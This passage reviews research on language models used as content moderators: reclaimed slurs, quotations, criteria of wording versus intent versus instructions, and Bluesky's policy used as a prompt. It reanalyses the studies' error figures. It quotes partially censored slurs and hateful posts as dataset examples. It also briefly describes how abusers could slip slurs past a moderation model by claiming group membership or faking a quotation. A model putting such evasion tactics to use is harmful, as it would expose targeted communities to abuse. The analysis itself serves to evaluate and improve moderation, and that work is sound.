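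MiniMax's explanations suggest a different cause from the one Gligorić and colleagues proposed. In one explanation, it identified the phrase as a quotation but still flagged the sentence for repeating something derogatory. Explaining the difference between use and mention may do little to correct a model that already recognises quotations. The written rule has to specify that quoting a phrase to object to it is allowed, because some people think nobody should repeat certain words.

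### When the speaker really uses the word

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge than quoted insults. A gay man who greets his friends with an anti-gay slur is using the word himself, so there is no quotation to recognise. Whether the greeting is affectionate depends partly on who he is, and the text may not reveal that.

Software that relies on the word itself will also flag harmless uses of it. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, Twitch's machine-learning filter for live chats. It blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or empower, but missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets. When the researchers added slurs to those hateful messages, AutoMod removed all of them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found milder forms of the same pattern in five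 commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs, but missed hate expressed in coded language.

At least one current model still wrongly flags reclaimed slurs. Eight of GLM's 13 wrongful flags on HateCheck sentences about Black people were on reclaimed slurs.

### Three hundred posts and eight systems

The most detailed test is Chance and Chang's study from November 2026. It uses 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (the anti-gay slur) and the b-word. Members of the targeted communities labelled the posts. The researchers counted a post as reclaimed if most of its annotators saw pride or camaraderie in it, and as derogatory otherwise. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

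The researchers tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard). All eight date from around 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

Agreement with the community, measured by Cohen's kappa, ran from −0.10 to 0.30. The formula for kappa is:

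kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and the community each label 59% of posts as reclaimed, but at random, they will agree on 0.59 × 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.41 = 52% of them. At the same 59% rates, a kappa of 0.30 means agreeing on about 66% of posts, and −0.10 means about 47%. A model that gives every post the same label has a kappa of zero, however many it gets right.

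WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. It is designed to detect harmful requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" verdict as "derogatory". The result is therefore more a sign that WildGuard is a bad choice for this job than evidence of how it interprets slurs. Still, platforms do reuse tools built for other purposes, and one that used WildGuard this way would block every reclaimed post in the set.

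Purpose-built systems were no better as a group than general-purpose models. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with a longer prompt. These two may be almost the same system. Omni-Moderation normally returns only scores, so the written answers attributed to it presumably came from GPT-4o or a closely related model.

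### How far the community agreed with itself

The posts and labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, for which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators through professional groups for Black people, queer people and women in AI. The annotators often disagreed. One took the post "B\*tches want a lemonade moment so bad" to be about Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense.

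Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters on a scale like kappa's. Alpha for whether a slur was reclaimed at all was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The models' agreement with the community was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, for which nearly every kappa was negative.

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. That may be true, but these labels are too unreliable to establish it. If six people agree no more often than they would by guessing, their majority vote is mostly noise, and even someone who understood every post perfectly couldn't match it.

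The labels have two other problems. Annotators reported posts in which the b-word meant an actual dog and the f-word meant a cigarette, as it can in British slang. A post like that is neither proud nor friendly, so it could end up labelled "derogatory". (Perspective handled one of them badly too. It gave "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity" a score 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it.)

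The other problem is that the models were answering a somewhat different question from the one behind the labels. When annotators decided whether a slur was reclaimed, they had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets. The models' basic prompt didn't mention the author's identity. Without that assumption, 58.5% of the annotators' answers called the posts derogatory, so many of the posts labelled reclaimed must also have received that answer.

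### Adding definitions

Chance and Chang's second prompt was meant to show whether definitions help. It made several changes at once:

- It described the model as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a moderation assistant.
- It told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word.
- It defined "reclaimed" as expressing pride, camaraderie or shared identity, and "derogatory" as expressing a low opinion.
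- It defined eight contexts in which a slur can appear, such as counterspeech, quotation and sarcasm.

ShieldGemma takes a policy instead of a question, so the researchers added to its hate speech policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. They made no second version for Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard.

The additions raised F1 for recognising reclaimed use with GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but lowered it with Llama 3 and WildChat. The second prompt also supplied the missing assumption about the author, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the definitions. Running that prompt without the assumption would have helped to separate the two effects.

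ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The model outputs the probability that a post breaks the policy, with a cut-off of 0.5. That probability fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With falls of that size, a reclaimed post that had scored 0.58 would drop to 0.45 and a derogatory one that had scored 0.54 would drop to 0.48, so both would pass. Part of the gain is therefore the same as the effect of raising the cut-off.

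Scores fell further overall for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. But the falls were almost equal for the n-word (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the derogatory posts' scores fell more (0.05 against 0.02). The F1 of 0.64 is also lower than the roughly 0.74 a system would get by labelling all 300 posts reclaimed, since most of them were.

Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more clearly than their verdicts. Explanations that had cited details such as emojis, hashtags and colloquial phrasing were now dominated by words from the definitions, whichever label the model chose. "Reclamatory", which appears only in the prompt with definitions, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models restate the criteria without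 using them to tell the posts apart. The evidence is ambiguous, because the paper's word counts ignore negation, and a careful human moderator applying such a rule would also write "this is not reclamatory".

Adding the definitions clearly harmed WildChat's performance. Its accuracy at identifying which of the eight contexts a post belonged to fell from 28% to 5%, below random guessing, because it put posts into just three categories.

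Wang and Song found that Hy4 and DeepSeek missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. Adding HateCheck's definition didn't significantly narrow the gap, even though it lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and after it was added, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about them that it had caught before. The reason given in its output was that immigrants weren't on the list. A platform that adds a definition to prevent one kind of error should therefore also check what the wording leaves out.

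### Telling the model who is speaking

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested the effect of the speaker's identity more directly. They took 109 tweets that contained slurs and were written by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and swapped in eight different slurs, such as "queer" and "dyke". Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each version would be harmful if the writer belonged to the targeted group, and whether it would be harmful if the writer did not.

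The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if a member of the group wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. They also agreed with each other much more than the annotators of the 300 posts did, with a kappa of 0.80 for members' posts. A detailed written definition of harm may have helped them agree. The question may have helped too, because people can agree that a post does no harm without agreeing that it expresses pride.

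The researchers tested three models, all now obsolete, with a basic prompt, a prompt that stated whether a member or an outsider had written the post, and a prompt that also included four worked examples. The table shows the results for posts by members, with the last column estimated from the published figures.

| | Precision | Recall | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 18% | 97% | about 81% |
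| GPT-3.5, author and examples | 31% | 90% | about 37% |
| LLaMA 2, basic prompt | 19% | 90% | about 70% |
| LLaMA 2, author stated | 18% | 92% | about 77% |
| LLaMA 2, author and examples | 40% | 78% | about 21% |

Just stating that a member had written the post helped GPT-3.5 a little but didn't help LLaMA 2. The worked examples helped both models a lot, perhaps because they showed how the author's identity should affect the judgment. They didn't help the third model, Mistral.

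For posts by outsiders, stating the author's identity raised GPT-3.5's recall from 64% to 80%. Its precision was 83%, but 82.4% of the posts were harmful, so flagging posts at random would have been about as precise. The word "outsider" seems to have made GPT-3.5 flag more posts, whether or not they were harmful.

Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on posts whose text reveals that the author is a member, for instance by saying "us", with F1 never exceeding 0.24. However, the published recall figures are consistent with a set containing only 15 harmful posts out of 464, so low precision was to be expected. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged an estimated 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with 81% across all members' posts. The models may therefore have used these clues somewhat, but far too little.

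### What a platform can know, and what an exemption gives away

The researchers in these experiments could state who the author was, but a platform usually doesn't know. Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes impossible to tell a speaker's identity from a short text. A profile may help, as the pronouns in tweet authors' profiles did in their study, but many people leave such details out, and some hide their gender identity for their own safety. To verify identity, a platform would have to ask users to prove their race or sexuality.

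A system that doesn't know whether a post's author belongs to the group a slur targets has to assume one or the other. Perspective's scores for the n-word fitted the assumption that the author was an outsider. They differed by 0.14 on average from the share of annotators who would report a post by an outsider, and by 0.42 from the share who would report the same post if a member wrote it. Chance and Chang's second prompt assumes that every post is by a member.

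Dorn and colleagues' percentages give a rough idea of how many errors each assumption causes. An example could use 1,000 posts like theirs, with an invented split of 800 by members and 200 by outsiders, and a model whose only errors come from the assumption. About 67% of posts are harmful only if an outsider wrote them.

| Assumed author of every post | Members' posts wrongly flagged | Outsiders' harmful posts missed |
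|---|---|---|
| An outsider | about 535 | 0 |
| A member | 0 | about 134 |

In this example, assuming that the poster belongs to the group the slur targets produces fewer errors, but only because members wrote most of the posts. Assuming that the poster is an outsider would produce fewer errors on a forum where outsiders write most of the posts containing slurs. The example is also too simple, because real outsiders don't write the same posts as members, and some of their abuse would be obvious under either assumption.

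A blanket exemption would also teach hostile users that they could get a slur through by adopting a friendly tone or claiming to belong to the targeted group, for example by adding "as a gay man" to a post or a flag to a profile. If the prompt includes the profile, the model receives that claim as evidence. Even a truthful claim doesn't show that a post is harmless, since members can abuse each other. In Dorn and colleagues' data, members' posts were more often harmful when they applied the slur to someone else.

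An exemption for mentioning a slur is easier to defend, because it depends much less on who is speaking. The annotators were less likely to object to an outsider writing a slur if that person was quoting it, recalling hearing it, discussing the word or replying to someone who had used it. Much of the evidence that a slur is only being mentioned is in the post itself, although a hostile user can fake a quotation too.

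Chance and Chang recommend human review for reclaimed slurs instead of more text in the prompt. The reviewer would need to see the conversation and the poster's profile, since even community members who saw only the post often disagreed about what it meant.

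## One text judged by three criteria

A text can break one rule and comply with another. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" contains no swearing or slurs and gives no instructions for killing, but it suggests that the writer wants someone dead. Whether a moderator should flag it depends on whether the rule covers words, instructions or intentions. Someone who quotes a slur to object to it breaks a rule about words but not one about intentions.

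In September 2026, Zhang, Peng and Loftin published a test of whether models apply the criterion in the prompt or react to how harmful a text seems in general. They found that the same model could flag too much under one criterion and too little under another.

### Wording, intent and instructions

Each prompt contained one text and one short policy, and the model had to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

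| Criterion | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive wording | Offensive or other sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant | Such expressions are absent, mild or incidental |
| Harmful intent | The writer expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or pressures others into it | The writer shows no such intention |
| Usable instructions | The text gives practical guidance or details that a reader could copy | The text only requests, mentions, reports or condemns harmful acts |

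The researchers deliberately made the wording criterion milder than a typical rule against profanity. It permits "This idea is f\*\*king cool", because the writer swears only for emphasis. A model that relies on the idea of toxicity it learned in training is therefore likely to flag too many texts.

The instructions criterion permits requests for instructions, even alarming ones, because the request itself doesn't help anyone do harm. The question about killing therefore violates the intent criterion but not the instructions criterion.

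### Turning scores into labels

The researchers used four existing datasets, whose original labels covered toxicity and similar categories instead of these three criteria. To make new labels, they had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rate each text from 0 to 10 on six features:

- *f*1: offensive or otherwise sensitive words
- *f*2: themes of harm, such as violence or self-harm
- *f*3: the writer's support for what the text describes
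- *f*4: organisation as steps or instructions
- *f*5: vivid, concrete detail
- *f*6: the writer's distance from what the text describes, such as criticism or neutral reporting

GPT-4.1 didn't see the three criteria, so it couldn't decide on a verdict first and then choose scores to fit. Fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For intent, the thresholds point to a rule of this form:

violating if *f*2 ≥ *h*, *f*3 ≥ *s* and *f*3 − *f*6 ≥ *d*

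The text must involve harm, the writer must support what the text describes, and that support must clearly outweigh any distance the writer takes from it. The last condition protects people who report or condemn something harmful.

One news comment claims that Somali immigrants have been less successful than any other group in Canada's history and that many commit violent crimes, then asks why anyone would want more of them. GPT-4.1 gave it 8 for harm, 4 for support and 0 for distance. The researchers' looser thresholds set *h*, *s* and *d* all to 2. The comment meets all three (8 ≥ 2, 4 ≥ 2 and 4 − 0 ≥ 2), so it counts as violating. Under their stricter thresholds of 5, 5 and 3, its support score is too low, so it is permitted. In the main experiment it counted as violating, and at least one model was marked wrong for permitting it.

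### Too many flags for wording, too few for intent

Two of the datasets consist mostly of ordinary online posts. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. X-Sensitive, from *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,000 tweets gathered with keywords for topics such as drugs, sex and self-harm. The third dataset, OpenAI's moderation dataset, comes from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and covers hate, violence, harassment, self-harm and sexual content. The fourth, ToxicChat, contains 10,166 messages that people typed to a chatbot.

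The four models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Newer models have since replaced all of them. On every dataset, GPT-5.2 and Gemini caught more than 90% of the texts that the original labels marked as violations.

Recall varied widely across the separate criteria. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of wording violations but only 33% of intent violations. The next table shows which error rate was higher on the two datasets the researchers examined most closely.

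| | Civil Comments | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive wording | Wrongful flags, all four models | Wrongful flags, all four models |
| Harmful intent | Missed violations, most models | Wrongful flags for GPT-5.2, Llama and Qwen; missed violations for Gemini |
| Usable instructions | Missed violations, most models | Wrongful flags for GPT-5.2, Llama and Qwen; missed violations for Gemini |

The wrongful flags for wording included "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" and a complaint that the ninth *Fast and Furious* film was "a load of shite". Each contains one mild swear word that isn't aimed at anyone. At least one model flagged each text, although the policy in the prompt permits mild and incidental swearing.

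Under the intent criterion, models let through hostile comments that contained no threat. One comment said teachers were pawns of a left-wing group and that "homosexual activists" directed the schools. The researchers suggest that models rely on the explicit wording of a typical threat and miss indirect hostility.

It is therefore misleading to call a model strict or lenient without naming the rule. GPT-5.2 was strict about wording and lenient about intent on the same news comments. If a platform responded to wrongful flags for swearing by telling the model to be more tolerant in general, the model could miss hostile intent even more often.

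### Why accuracy was still 91%

GPT-5.2 missed two thirds of the intent violations on Civil Comments but still had an accuracy of 0.91, because few of the comments violated the intent criterion. If *p* is the share that did, missed violations alone made up 0.67*p* of all verdicts. Only 9% of all verdicts were wrong, so *p* was at most about 14%, allowing for rounding.

Suppose the share was 10%. Out of 1,000 comments, the reported recall and accuracy would then give:

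| | Violating (100) | Permitted (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 23 |
| Let through | 67 | 877 |

A model that never flagged anything would classify 900 comments correctly, compared with 910 for GPT-5.2. On three of the four datasets, accuracy often rose when the researchers replaced the original labels with labels for a single criterion, especially intent or instructions. Violations were rarer under a single criterion, which could explain much of this rise even if the models judged no better.

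The table of error directions compares error rates, not counts. As in the Reddit tests, wrongful flags would make up a larger share of the errors if violations were rarer.

### Two criteria, two verdicts

The researchers also compared each model's verdicts on the same text under two criteria, because separate scores don't show whether a model changes its verdict for the right texts. If the labels differ, as they do for the question about killing, the model must flag the text under one criterion and pass it under the other to succeed. Llama flagged that question under both.

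The next table shows how often models got both verdicts right when a text's intent and instructions labels differed.

| | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI's dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

Every model did worse on ToxicChat than chance, since tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time. A model that always gave both criteria the same verdict would score zero on this test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often merge intent and instructions into a single judgment.

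Models did better when the wording label differed from the intent or instructions label. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right for 74% of texts whose wording and intent labels differed, and 80% of those whose wording and instructions labels differed. It can tell wording apart from the other two criteria to some extent, so it isn't simply ignoring the policy.

Models can also fail when a text has the same label for intent and instructions. One ToxicChat user asked, "If I want to avoid piracy websites, which specific sites should I avoid most?" The question is permitted under both criteria. Llama passed it for intent but flagged it for instructions, which seems to be because it contains the word "piracy", although it doesn't name any sites.

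The intent label is more debatable here, because the question may be a trick to get a list of piracy sites from a chatbot that would refuse a direct request. Either way, the question contains no instructions, so Llama's flag is wrong under the policy it was given.

Models probably did so poorly on ToxicChat because of what people write to chatbots. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that social media users typically state their views, while chatbot users often ask questions or give orders. The instructions criterion permits nearly all such requests, yet models wrongly flagged "how to seduce women." and "make a sexy novel" under it. A chatbot's developer may want to screen requests for harmful instructions, and a model trained to do so may find it hard to judge only whether a text contains such instructions. The 6% to 17% range is therefore good evidence that models confuse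 these two criteria on requests, but a poor estimate of how often they would do so on ordinary posts.

### How good are the labels?

All these results depend on the labels derived from GPT-4.1's scores. To check those labels, five people with research backgrounds in language technology labelled 200 texts from the four datasets without seeing the scores or the models' verdicts. The researchers chose many texts whose labels differed between criteria, so the sample was harder than average.

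| | Wording | Intent | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agreed with each other (average) | 70% | 71% | 83% |
| An annotator agreed with the label (average) | 77% | 80% | 92% |
| The majority agreed with the label | 82% | 84% | 98% |

The last row may somewhat overstate the labels' accuracy, because it leaves out texts for which the majority answer was "uncertain" or the annotators had no single most common answer. The labels still seem accurate enough to compare intent with instructions. If 84% of the intent labels and 98% of the instructions labels are right, both are right for at least 82% of texts. Label errors alone couldn't then lower a good model's score to 17%.

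However, the annotators had much more guidance than the models, which were given only a short policy. The annotators' guidelines ran to several pages and included worked examples, one of which was the question about killing, marked as permitted under the instructions criterion. Zhang and colleagues say they wanted to test criteria as vague as real ones, and acknowledge that clearer prompts might help. Testing the models with the annotators' guidelines would show how many of the errors come from the short policies.

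A more basic weakness of the intent labels is that the formula checks whether a text involves harm and whether the writer supports something, but not whether the writer supports the harm. The writer of the comment about Somali immigrants mentions violent crime but plainly opposes it, and favours letting in fewer immigrants. That may be prejudice, but the prompt asked whether the writer endorsed harmful behaviour, so "no" would be a defensible answer.

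Because intent violations are rare, a few mistakes of this kind would distort recall badly. Suppose the formula labels 100 of 1,000 comments as violating, and these include every real violation plus 5% of the permitted comments. Only about 53 of the 100 would be real violations, so a perfect model would have a measured recall of 53%. GPT-5.2's 33% is lower than that, so it may well miss many real violations, but the true share it misses could be much smaller than two thirds.

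### Changing the thresholds or the labelling model

Zhang and colleagues repeated the paired test with the looser and stricter thresholds. The share of ToxicChat texts that models judged correctly on both intent and instructions stayed very low, at 11% to 13% for GPT-5.2, 4% to 6% for Llama and 14% to 15% for Qwen. The exact thresholds therefore don't explain why models confuse these two criteria.

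Other results changed more with the thresholds. On X-Sensitive, Llama's figure for the same pair was 22% in the main experiment, 10% with the looser thresholds and 3% with the stricter ones. These checks cover only the paired test, so they don't show whether the 33% recall for intent would also change. It might, because two of the four missed intent violations the researchers print have a support score of 4 and would be permitted under the stricter setting.

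Changing a threshold also can't reveal a mistake in the scores themselves. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in details such as the order of the questions and whether the model saw tweets singly or in groups of six. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and the version. Repeated runs of the same version mostly agreed, so a researcher who used only one model and one version would see little sign of this uncertainty.

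The choice of GPT-4.1 could also favour some of the tested models over others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) scored models' answers to exam questions against another model's answers. This method overrated models weaker than the reference model, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. GPT-5.2 comes from the same company as GPT-4.1 but is stronger, so its scores could be too high or too low. Scoring separate features may reduce the problem, since GPT-4.1 gave no verdict for the tested models to match.

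### Do models read the rule?

Other experiments have changed the rule and kept the text the same. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule in the prompt and deleted only that rule, so that the texts were now permitted. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly let through 64% of them, and 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply whatever policy it receives, let through only 36%.

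In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) judged the same 2,000 texts by rules for different settings. GPT-4.1's precision was 72% under shopping-review rules, which forbid insults in general, but 51% under esports-chat rules, which forbid only insults about gender. The researchers suggest that models react to offensive words even when a rule permits them.

Part of the drop may occur because fewer texts break the esports rules. If the share of violating texts fell from 45% to 25%, precision would fall from 72% to about 51% even if GPT-4.1's error rates stayed the same. These two shares are invented, but the dataset has 591 general insults and only 176 about gender. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models by only 0.03 on this task.

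There is also good evidence that models respond to the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) had models judge records of what AI agents had done, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Switching to the lenient policy reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should. But rewriting a policy without changing its meaning also reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs.

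The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks and differed only in how serious a violation had to be. A model could switch to the lenient policy by judging harm the same way but requiring more of it before calling a text unsafe. That wouldn't work for Zhang and colleagues' criteria, because a text can be very harmful by one and harmless by another. A model may therefore adapt well when a platform relaxes a rule, but perform poorly when the platform replaces a rule about offensive words with one about intent.

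## Bluesky's policy in the prompt: labels, reasons, detailed rules and examples

The policies in those experiments were mostly a few lines long, much shorter than real ones. Meta's has about 26,000 words, and the policy of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has about 3,000. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how models' errors change as more of Bluesky's policy goes into the prompt, and whether examples of past decisions can replace the written rules. Detailed rules made models flag fewer harmless posts, but examples often made them flag more.

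### Four sets of posts

Bluesky makes its posts and moderation labels public. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025 and built a benchmark called ModerationBench, with about 1,000 posts in each of four sets.

| Set | Source | Share the researchers judged violating |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Everything posted on Bluesky | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% |
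| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Verified news organisations, universities, governments and charities | 0% |

A post counts as violating here if it needs a label such as "rude", "threat" or "porn". Bluesky allows much adult content if it is labeled correctly, so a wrongful flag wouldn't always lead to removal.

Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They saw the text and images but not the surrounding conversation, which matters most for deciding whether a post is rude.

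### From short labels to detailed rules

Every prompt described the labels, which took 242 words. The researchers then added one or both of two longer texts:

- The reasons are Bluesky's community guidelines, 1,574 words on principles such as safety and respect for others.
- The detailed rules are 1,198 words on what each label covers and exempts.

The researchers tested four prompts: labels alone, labels with reasons, labels with detailed rules, and labels with both reasons and detailed rules. They tried each prompt on ten open models and on Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, which newer models have since replaced.

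On random posts, models flagged the most when the prompt gave only the labels, far more than the human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. The reasons helped less. They reduced flagging in most models, but adding them to the detailed rules slightly increased it in some.

The detailed rules may have helped by adding exemptions. The short description of "rude" covers "crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose", which could include swearing at a broken printer. The detailed rules exempt crude language that expresses exasperation or excitement and doesn't attack anyone. They also exempt hyperbole and dark humour from the rule on threats. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) had advised platforms to list what a category excludes before what it includes, because most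 posts don't belong in it. The Bluesky result is consistent with exemptions helping, but Majumdar and colleagues didn't test them separately. Some of their detailed rules also widen a label, such as "sexual", which comes to cover any visible underwear.

The design of the test may also have raised F1. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet write detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. For the labels that people assign, they took wording from Bluesky's transparency report. The researchers also labelled the posts, using their own guidelines for hard cases such as figurative threats and political criticism, and the detailed rules address some of these cases. The higher F1 therefore shows that models agree more with annotators when the prompt contains something close to the annotators'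 own standard, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree more with Bluesky's moderators.

Most verdicts were the same under all four prompts. Gemma 4, an open Google model, gave the same verdict each time for 95% of random posts. But because so few posts violate the policy, changing a few percent of verdicts can halve the number of flags.

### Twenty-one errors each

This table shows the results on random posts with the complete policy in the prompt. The paper gives only precision and recall, so the counts are inferred from those figures. They fit a set of 988 posts, 24 of which violated the policy.

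| | Precision | Recall | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 16 | 8 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 14 | 10 | 31 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 3 | 21 | 0 |

Bluesky's system applies fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm, to Hive's image scores. Human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. High thresholds and a limited number of moderators could explain why all of Bluesky's errors were missed violations.

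Gemini and Bluesky's system each made 21 errors. All of Bluesky's were missed violations, while 13 of Gemini's were wrongful flags. Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's F1 was nearly three times that of Bluesky's system (0.60 against 0.22), but Gemini is better only if catching 13 more violating posts is worth wrongly flagging 13 harmless ones. GPT-5.6 made 41 errors, more than the 24 that a system would make by never flagging anything.

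With only 24 violating posts, these scores are very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence intervals are:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 47% to 82% | 38% to 72% |
| GPT-5.6 | 39% to 76% | 20% to 46% |
| Bluesky's own system | 4% to 31% | 44% to 100% |

Gemini's recall was higher than GPT-5.6's by two posts, which is very weak evidence about which model misses more violations. The difference in wrongful flags is more reliable. Even if the two models wrongly flagged entirely different posts, the case least favourable to finding a real difference, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 31 to 13 only about 1% of the time.

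The intervals also assume that the labels are right. The two annotators at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than were finally labeled as violating, so another pair might have produced noticeably different scores. The perfect precision of Bluesky's system is based on three posts, and in the moderated set the researchers agreed with only about 84% of its labels.

Bluesky users published about 3.7 million posts a day in this period. At the rates in the table, Gemini would wrongly flag roughly 50,000 of them a day and GPT-5.6 roughly 120,000.

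The other sets were easier. Gemini, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 all reached an F1 of 0.92 on the moderated posts, and none flagged any safe posts in that set. On near-moderated posts, Gemini had a precision of 80% and a recall of 87%. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of the permitted posts in this set, compared with 1.3% of those in the random set, but its precision was higher than on the random set because a third of the near-moderated posts were violations.

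Some verdicts are hard to call right or wrong. Gemma 4 classified "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" as a threat, citing the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 passed it, citing the exemption for vigorous debate. When two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and chose the better verdict, they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.27). A longer policy gives a model more exemptions to apply, but someone still has to decide which one covers the post.

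### Examples in place of rules

The researchers also tried replacing the reasons and detailed rules with examples. They kept the short label descriptions and added ten posts for each label, taken from Bluesky's past decisions, along with ten safe posts from organisations. They selected the examples in three ways:

- at random
- by choosing typical posts, those closest in meaning to the average post with that label
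- by choosing the posts most similar to the one under review

Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full written policy, and GPT-5.6's was 0.42, up from 0.41. But for GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4, a similar F1 came with a different mix of errors (counts again inferred):

| Full written policy → typical examples | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
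| Gemini 3.5 | 16 → 16 | 13 → 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 → 21 | 31 → 56 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 → 22 | 22 → 48 |

For these two models, switching to examples had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a post. Given typical examples, Gemma 4 flagged 27 posts in the moderated set that it passed under the written policy. The annotators had judged 22 of them harmless, including one that read "Performative horseshit".

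Examples similar to the post under review made most models flag far more:

| Share of random posts flagged | Typical examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28% | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 23% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22% | 33% |

The human annotators flagged about 2.4%. Gemini was an exception and stayed below 6% no matter how the researchers chose the examples. Across all the models, wrongful flags for rudeness rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones.

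Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the similar examples led models to match superficial words and images. The choice of examples probably made this worse, although the researchers didn't test it. If someone posts a mild complaint about a politician, the prompt will contain ten rude posts, ten intolerant ones and ten threats, probably many of them about politicians. The only harmless examples come from organisations such as newspapers and universities, not from ordinary users, so the complaint will usually sound more like the violating posts.

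The open models also judged each post in three separate requests, about sexual, graphic and hostile content, and a post counted as flagged if the model flagged it in any of them. That may have made the models flag more posts when the prompt included examples. It can't explain the difference in results between typical and similar examples, because the researchers used the same three requests for both.

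*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) also supports the idea that harmless examples matter. It tested two models that read instructions like a language model but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. With each ModerationBench post, the models also received the five most similar posts in the benchmark, whether the annotators had judged these safe or unsafe. This raised the F1 of one model, Jev, from 0.73 to 0.79. The test probably overstates the benefit, because the examples added to a newspaper's post would usually be other organisations' posts, all labelled safe.

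Mazzoni and Failla found better evidence on the Reddit comments from *PluRule*, where the examples came from separate training data. With the rules and five similar cases from the same community, Jev picked out the broken rule for 44% of violating comments, up from 35% with the rules alone. It also correctly passed 63% of the permitted comments, up from 61%. For the other model, Laya, similar examples on ModerationBench raised accuracy from 47% to 66% with one form of question and lowered it from 62% to 51% with another.

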